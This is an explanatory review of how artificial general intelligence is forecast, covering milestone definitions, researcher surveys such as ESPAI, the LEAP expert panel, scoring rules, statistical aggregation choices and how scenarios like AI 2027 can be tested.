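# Forecasting artificial general intelligence: the methods, their track record, and what scenario analyses have and have not tested

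## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of its arrival come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of practised forecasters, prediction markets, measured trends and mathematical models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from mid-century towards the near term. Researchers and governments also write scenarios, which describe how events might unfold. The best known is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

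A date for AGI is not very informative by itself, because forecasters define the term differently and attach different conditions to their answers. The single year in a headline may be a median, a most likely year, or neither.

### The milestones

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median date for FAOL was about 70 years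 later than the median for HLMI, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the two milestones should therefore fall close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possibility they raise is that respondents may have taken FAOL to require actual adoption, despite the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues also describe FAOL as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

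Even the abbreviation HLMI has no fixed meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, expands it as "human-level machine intelligence" and defines it as machines doing more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Suppose two researchers both expect machines to pass the 90 per cent mark in 2030 and master the remaining tasks in 2045. The one using the 2019 definition would forecast HLMI for 2030, while the one using Grace and colleagues' definition would forecast it for 2045.

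Some forecasters consider only mental work and set a higher standard of comparison. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, uses AGI to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI). The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* considered a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. That system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people.

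Other milestones concern AI's contribution to AI research, because a system that speeds up this research could bring later milestones closer. An early one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding. The practical test is whether the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea to research as a whole, so that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Ignoring cost, TED-AI could also do this work, so SAR should arrive no later than TED-AI. A later milestone is superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

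Unlike all of these, transformative AI is defined by its consequences, usually as AI that changes the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a definition closer to strategic concerns. His version is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

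### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. The first is the existence of the capability in some system, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without any test that could confirm it. The second is operational deployment, when widely used products and workflows include the capability. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

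Nobody can convert one kind of date into the other by adding a standard delay. Productivity rose across whole sectors two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues also allow that a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. But signing up for a chatbot is a much shallower change than reorganising a factory, so ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence of how long the deeper change will take.

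HLMI and FAOL, as Grace and colleagues defined them, both belong to the capability stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI falls slightly past that stage because it excludes systems that developers keep in-house. Transformative AI, as usually defined, belongs to the last stage.

Forecasts also depend on conditions. Respondents to the HLMI question assumed that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The AI Futures Project said in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates are now based on the assumption that progress is as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it. The group admitted that it had been unclear on this point before, with some members assuming one thing while its documentation implied another. A law that slowed AI development would not prove such a forecast wrong, because the forecast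 assumes that no such law exists.

### The objection from uneven abilities

Some AI researchers think forecasting AGI is misconceived because AI abilities develop unevenly. A system may write software like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues cite a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks, and to a higher standard, when the work was within the model's range, but did substantially worse when it was outside. If abilities stay this uneven, forecasters have no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine performance across fields. On this view, the question "when will AGI arrive?" has no answer because no particular event would count as its arrival.

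Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition covering *all* tasks at the level of human experts remains coherent however uneven a system's abilities are, because the threshold is met when the weakest ability reaches that level. But this is little help in measuring progress towards the threshold. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent contain. The reply helps less with definitions that require only "most" valuable work, since somebody still has to decide how to weigh one task against another.

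Ord accepts the vagueness and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and carry cameras for the view above it, even though no one can name the step at which they will enter it. The concept of the cloud is useful to them at the foot of the mountain, but much less so in the haze at the cloud's edge. Ord thinks AI has reached the haze, and notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI. If Ord is right, forecasts with precise criteria become more valuable as the general term becomes less useful.

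### A timeline as a probability distribution

In this field a "timeline" is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, and a full one gives a probability for every year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts of the researcher surveys usually present the result as a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each year. The median is the year at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The spread is often given as an 80 per cent interval, which runs from the year the curve crosses 10 per cent to the year it crosses 90 per cent. Ajeya Cotra's model, for example, estimates the computing power AGI needs from that of the brain and of evolution. In a collection of older forecasts, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, listed the model's 10 per cent year as 2031, its median as 2052 and its 90 per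 cent year as some time after 2100. Epoch AI warned that the forecasts in its collection define their targets differently, so averages across them need care.

The most likely single year of arrival, the mode, can fall well before the median. For example, if a milestone that has not yet been reached has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the probability of arrival is 10 per cent in the first year, 9 per cent in the second (a tenth of the remaining 90), 8.1 per cent in the third, and lower in each later year. The mode is therefore the first year, but the median is year 7. This is because the chance that the milestone is still to come after *n* years is 0.9 to the power *n*, which first drops below one half in year 7 and below one tenth in year 22. The probabilities in real timelines usually rise to a peak before they fall, but they are also lopsided, because arrival cannot come earlier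 than now and can come very late.

In March 2026, Ord reported Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of TED-AI. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Calling this "a 2028 forecast" would suggest that Kokotajlo expected TED-AI by 2028, which he thought unlikely. Saying "four years", based on the median, would also mislead most listeners, who in Ord's view would take it to mean something like three to five.

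Some newspaper reports about *AI 2027* confused the mode of a forecast with its median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year at publication, but his median had already moved to 2028. Newspapers later reported that he had postponed his prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that several of them had compared the old mode with new medians or model outputs. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in about nine months, but comparing the new median with the old mode made the change look a year larger.

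A median can also be conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happened. Someone who held both views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept that median but declined to rule out arrival within nine months.

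### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was a good one, but a record of many forecasts is more informative. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen, and likewise for their other probabilities. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero, and anyone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

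Three hypothetical forecasters, Anna, Ben and Clara, answer the same ten questions, seven of which turn out "yes". Anna gives 70 per cent to all ten, and her Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, where lower is better. Ben gives 90 per cent to all ten. Each hit adds only 0.01 to his total, but each miss adds 0.81, so he scores 0.25, the same as if he had answered 50 per cent every time. Clara gives 100 per cent to five events, all of which happen, and 40 per cent to the other five, of which two happen. Her score is 0.12. Anna and Clara are both perfectly calibrated, but Clara scores better because she also distinguished the likelier events from the less likely ones.

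Forecasts of AGI are hard to score this way because the event comes once, if at all. One can split a timeline into separate questions (by 2028? by 2030?), but they are not independent tests, since an arrival in 2029 would settle every later question. One can score forecasts of nearer events, such as results on a particular AI test, but Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

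### Scenarios, and four ways to test them

A forecast attaches a probability to an event, ideally with written rules for deciding whether it occurred. A scenario describes a whole course of events, with or without a probability, so that people can think through causes, consequences and responses. Each added detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true as written. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said the team tried to write what they thought most likely on large matters, such as timing and government involvement. They then filled in details they knew to be improbable, including exactly what goals the AI would have.

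So it would be unreasonable to reject a scenario because some detail failed to occur. Scenarios can still be tested in at least four ways, and a scenario that passes one test may fail another.

The simplest way to test a scenario is to compare its dated claims with events. If a scenario places a development 12 months after publication and it takes 16, events have moved at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace. In 2026 the AI Futures Project applied this method to its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. It also recorded predictions that were wrong, including a consolidation of China's AI projects in mid-2026. The project was assessing its own work, and its estimate depends on which measures it included and how it combined them.

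A forecast can get its dates right for the wrong reasons, so its causal steps need a separate test. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. Capable systems could appear on schedule through larger investment alone, in which case the scenario's dates would be accurate but its account of what happens next would be unsupported. Testing this step requires measuring how much faster researchers work with AI than they would without it, which is harder to observe than a test score or a company's revenue. The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story.

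To test whether a scenario improves its readers' judgement, an experimenter can give it to one group and withhold it from another, then compare the Brier scores of their forecasts or the quality of their decisions. A scenario that never comes true might still improve judgement by drawing attention to a possibility that people had neglected. Vividness might also lead readers to overrate the one path a scenario describes, so even an accurate scenario could fail to improve their judgement.

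In the last test, planners consider how a proposed policy would do in several scenarios and look for those in which it fails. A plan that does acceptably in all of them is robust, even if it is the best choice in none. Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's distribution suggests why this matters. The next US presidential term was the most likely one for TED-AI to arrive in, at 35 per cent, so a plan built for that term alone would have about a two in three chance of being built for the wrong one. Planners can use this test without agreeing on probabilities, but it reveals a plan's weakness only if someone has thought to include a scenario in which the plan fails.

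## Surveys of AI researchers

The questions about HLMI and FAOL come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier, smaller poll that used a less demanding definition of "high-level machine intelligence", requiring it to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. ESPAI surveys far more people and repeats nearly the same questions each time, so it can also show how expectations change.

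### From invitations to a median year

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find contact details for among the previous year's authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal, about 20,000 people, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The first two rounds had covered only two of those conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the vague wording, payments of about $50 and repeated reminders were meant to recruit people with no special interest in the subject. About 15 per cent took part. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median response rate of 26 per cent, but rates of around 10 per cent are normal for mailing lists this long.

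Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The survey also randomly assigns respondents to one of two forms of the timing questions. Half are given probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half are given years and estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). Both forms produce three points on a cumulative probability curve for each respondent.

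Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points to fill in the rest of the curve. Gamma distributions are lopsided curves that, here, start at the present and can stretch far into the future. The researchers then take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each calendar year, and the headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50 per cent. If three respondents gave HLMI by 2047 chances of 5, 50 and 95 per cent, the headline date would be 2047, although only one of them gave it a 50 per cent chance by then.

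Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few people give enormous answers. Adamczewski calculated that, among respondents asked how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50 per cent likely, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

### Results from 2016 to 2024

The first three rounds produced these dates for a 50 per cent chance:

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
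|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one year, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The year with a 10 per cent chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the four extra publication venues had much effect on opinion. But each round draws a new sample, so it is hard to tell how much of a shift comes from researchers changing their minds and how much from different people responding. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly.

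Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date became earlier in 21 cases and later in 11, and the average shift was one year. Nearer milestones have less room to move, but researchers seem to have revised their view of HLMI more, even relative to the length of the wait. The expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, and the same proportional change would have moved a task ten years away by about three years.

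The latest ESPAI round was conducted in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The forecast for at least one milestone moved later, however. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of recent predictions, that the median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, compared with 2050 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the same month the survey was published. Because the researchers answered 21 months before publication, their forecasts predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

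### The 69-year gap and other effects of wording

In the 2023 survey, the year by which the aggregate forecast reached 50 per cent was 69 years later for full automation of labour (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each respondent got one of the two questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a difference between the two groups. Either respondents thought the questions were about different things, or the wording itself changed their expectations.

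Besides confusion between feasibility and adoption, the order of the questions may have contributed to the gap. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. This exercise directs attention to the hardest cases, while someone who reads "every task" without it may picture ordinary ones. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. In addition, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. That could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents expected a disruption capable of delaying research for decades. The survey did not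 vary these features one at a time. Showing half the respondents the list of occupations before the HLMI question would test how much the list matters.

Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the question fixes the probability or the year. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability at fixed dates gave a median of 30 per cent at 20 years and reached 50 per cent only at 40 years. After curve fitting, the two forms put the 50 per cent point at 17 and 34 years respectively. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weight them equally, so the published date of 2047 combines two randomly chosen groups whose answers differ by a factor of two.

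Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others did. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less swayed, but nobody has repeated the experiment with ESPAI's respondents.

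AI researchers' answers to an unchanged question can be very stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL) exceeded 60 years each time. But answers change when what looks like the same question is worded differently. This suggests that many respondents have no date in mind beforehand and work one out from whatever the question makes them think about.

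ESPAI is therefore better evidence of a change in expectations than of their level. The large shift in 2023 does not depend on the form of the question, because even the later of that year's two HLMI forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Some of the answers also fit together badly. The 2023 forecasts put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem three years after machines become better than humans at every task. That order is odd, though not strictly contradictory, since humans have also failed to solve such problems. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentator who writes as thezvi objected to another answer from the same round, a median chance of only 10 per cent that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. The commentator argued that a machine that beats people at everything, using a very different architecture, is already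 vastly better on the first day. HLMI as defined could be only slightly better than humans at each task, so the answer is less absurd than this objection suggests. But the answer does require AI's weakest ability to pass the human level while its strongest are still not far above it, which is hard to reconcile with how unevenly those abilities have developed.

### How much the analysis changes the date

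Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much of the result comes from the respondents' answers and how much from the statistical methods. Three changes affect the numbers: Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, replaced the gamma distribution with a flexible curve that passes through all three of a respondent's points, and took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean, which Grace and colleagues had used.

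| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski gives 2110 as the original method's median for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The new median is 26 years later than the HLMI date that most reports of the survey quoted, but that does not make it more authoritative. Adamczewski was moderately confident that combining the two questions was an improvement, but had very low confidence in taking the median. A combined date describes neither HLMI nor FAOL if respondents understood them as different events. But if they are the same event, quoting only the HLMI figure leaves out the people who gave the later answers.

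Errors from fitting gamma curves made only a small difference to the aggregate results, although a fitted curve can badly misrepresent an individual's answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98 per cent.

The choice of aggregation method matters much more because opinion is so divided, especially about FAOL. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the respondents' probabilities form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100 per cent, so the mean mostly reflects the relative size of the two camps. By 2500 a majority are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived, but the remaining sceptics keep the mean down, and the original method does not reach 80 per cent until 2843. A median ignores how extreme the minority is, so it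 gives a narrower forecast, with 55 years between the 20 and 80 per cent points, compared with 79 for HLMI under the original method. The experts still disagree widely despite the narrower forecast. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1 to 60 per cent.

A third way to combine forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For forecasts of 1 per cent and 10 per cent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2 per cent. If the first forecaster becomes ten times more sceptical and says 0.1 per cent, the ordinary mean barely falls, to 5.05 per cent, while the geometric mean falls to about 1.0 per cent, so it reflects the sceptic's confidence more. This method fails on the ESPAI data because many of the fitted curves are practically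 at zero or 100 per cent, and one such answer pulls the combined forecast towards the same extreme. Adamczewski could apply it only after capping extreme answers, and found that a cap at about 10 and 90 per cent roughly reproduces the ordinary mean. In effect, the published method discounts any confidence beyond those limits, even though half the respondents had to name the years for exactly those two probabilities.

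Adamczewski recommends quoting two points from the distribution, such as a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, instead of a single year. This is sensible with any method, because choices that most readers never hear about move the 50 per cent date by decades.

### Whether optimists are more likely to answer

Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Researchers who expect AGI soon might be more willing to take the survey, and people who expect little from AI might not become AI researchers.

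Some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to participate, objecting that many assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts argues that such cases are rare, because only about 15 per cent of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and 95 per cent of those who answer at least one reach the end. In 2024 it asked people who had declined why they had done so. Only 12 replied, two of whom mentioned concerns about the consequences of such research, so their answers are very weak evidence about the tens of thousands who did not reply.

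AI Impacts is defending its own survey here, and most of its evidence concerns the answers about extinction. For example, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else. That is a good reply to the charge that worried researchers inflated the risk figures, but it does not show that the dates are unbiased. The most relevant evidence on dates is about where respondents studied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier, whereas the objection implies it should be later.

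But this corrects for only one known difference, and 85 per cent of the people invited did not take part. Suppose the respondents give HLMI by 2047 a 50 per cent chance on average, and those who did not respond would have given it 30 per cent. The average for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30, or 33 per cent, and the median date would be well after 2047. No evidence suggests a difference that large, but with such a low response rate it is possible. AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with the rest, which would test directly for a difference.

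The other kind of selection occurs when people choose to work on AI, long before they are invited to take a survey. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 per cent of surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic, but 39 per cent of surveyed American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People who work on AI may expect more because they know more, or they may have joined the field because they already expected more, and this kind of comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The employees of one leading company also do not represent everyone who publishes at an AI conference. Even if AI researchers were biased towards optimism, that would not show that their forecast dates are too early, and Todd found that AI experts' forecasts over the past 18 months had mostly been too slow.

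### The claim that AGI is always 20 years away

A 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. People often dismiss surveys of AI researchers by claiming that experts have always given that range, and they usually cite this paper as support. But the paper collected predictions that people chose to make in public. Somebody who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to announce it, and 15 to 25 years is close enough to interest an audience but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

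ESPAI puts the question to everyone on its list, and its results do not fit the pattern of AGI always being 20 years away. Under that pattern, the forecast date would move one year later each year. The HLMI date instead moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then 24. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who were asked about an easier milestone, also gave forecasts outside the range, at 26 to 36 years from the poll's first publication in 2014.

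But the 2023 result falls inside it. A sceptic could reply that researchers' forecasts have only now reached the usual distance, and that the predicted date will start moving later. Later surveys can test this. If the wait is still about 24 years in 2030, that would support the sceptic, but it would not prove that the forecasters were unreasonable. Someone who gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance in each year that it has not yet arrived will always have a median seven years ahead. That forecast could be criticised only if new evidence should have changed the 10 per cent.

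### Delphi studies

ESPAI's respondents answer alone and never learn what the others said. Many misjudge how much they disagree. In a group of 671 who were asked how far their view on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44 per cent said "not much" and 10 per cent said "a lot". Yet among respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, the middle 70 per cent of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

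In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, and the organisers send everyone a summary of the results, often with the reasons people gave. The experts may then revise their answers, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds with less embarrassment and are less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

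This procedure could resolve some of the puzzles in ESPAI. Organisers could tell the panel that one group had dated HLMI to 2047 and another had dated FAOL to 2116, and ask the experts to reconcile the two dates. Anyone who had taken FAOL to mean adoption could say so and correct their answer, while a gap that survived several rounds would point to a real difference in what people expect. However, experts may move towards the middle simply to match the others. If a panel's answers start between 7 and 50 years and all end near 20, the panel has become more confident, but it has become more accurate only if the members who moved had learned something about AI.

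## Forecasting panels, prediction markets and asset prices

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025, with five or six forecasting questions each time, whereas a Delphi study ends after a few rounds. If the average answer moves, the institute can check which members changed their minds. It can also compare members' short-term forecasts with events and see whether the more accurate members hold different views about the long term.

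### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

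ESPAI invited everyone who had published at certain venues, whereas LEAP sought people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. LEAP's organisers listed highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study AI and staff of prominent think tanks, and let invitees recommend others. About 7 per cent of the roughly 4,000 people listed took part, less than half of ESPAI's response rate, though taking part in LEAP requires a much larger commitment.

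People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14 per cent of the invitees but 28 per cent of the respondents. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 18 per cent of invitees and 8 per cent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by "raking", which adjusts the weight of each person's answers until the sample matches the invitation list on age, experience, affiliation and several other traits. The correction hardly changed the results. But it can adjust only for traits that the organisers recorded, so it would miss a difference in outlook between an economist who accepted the invitation and one of the same age and background who did not.

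Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The prizes use scoring rules that reward honesty, such as the Brier score. If a member believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, they should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. This works well for a question about next year but gives members little reason to think hard about 2050, since nobody could collect the prize for decades.

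Members also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes too. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The explanations are useful because people can give the same forecast for incompatible reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for data centres and company valuations. Some thought the building boom was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to pay for it.

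Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups when asked the same precisely worded question, which lends little support to the common view that engineers are bullish and economists sceptical.

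### The panel's forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute put a question about AGI to the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. The question was about a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, with the human standard fixed at 2025 performance. In a footnote to its summary, the institute paraphrases the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system might meet the first standard years before the second, for example by outperforming nine in ten lawyers but not the best one.

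The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also thought agreement 80 per cent likely, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Without that assumption the dates are later. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80 per cent gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, which would put their unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate, because the 80 per cent and the dates are separate medians and may have come from different people. The answer also depends partly on the panel's opinion: if AGI arrived in 2040 and the panel took five years to agree that it had, the correct answer would be 2045.

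LEAP's experts gave a surprisingly late date compared with ESPAI's respondents. In 2023, ESPAI's researchers gave 2047 for HLMI, which includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than human labour. LEAP's experts gave 2050 for an easier milestone, after two and a half more years of rapid progress. LEAP uses a different sample, and it takes a median where ESPAI averages fitted curves. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

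No earlier LEAP survey had asked for an AGI date, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the panel members' timelines have shortened. This survey did repeat a mid-2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than one level and 11 per cent moved down by more than one. The size of that last group suggests that some members were working out a fresh answer each time.

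Short summaries of the panel's results can lose these details. Good Judgment, the company through which LEAP recruited its superforecasters, objected to the institute's post about an earlier survey on when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report was much less bullish than the post. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report.

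### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree with each other. An earlier project by the same institute found a wide gap between such groups and tried to close it through argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

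Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, so the organisers could see whether contact with the other group changed anyone's mind.

The tournament changed very few minds. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. They also disagreed about timelines. Superforecasters gave a median chance of about 21 per cent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and experts gave a median of about 46 per cent, although no more than 15 experts answered that question.

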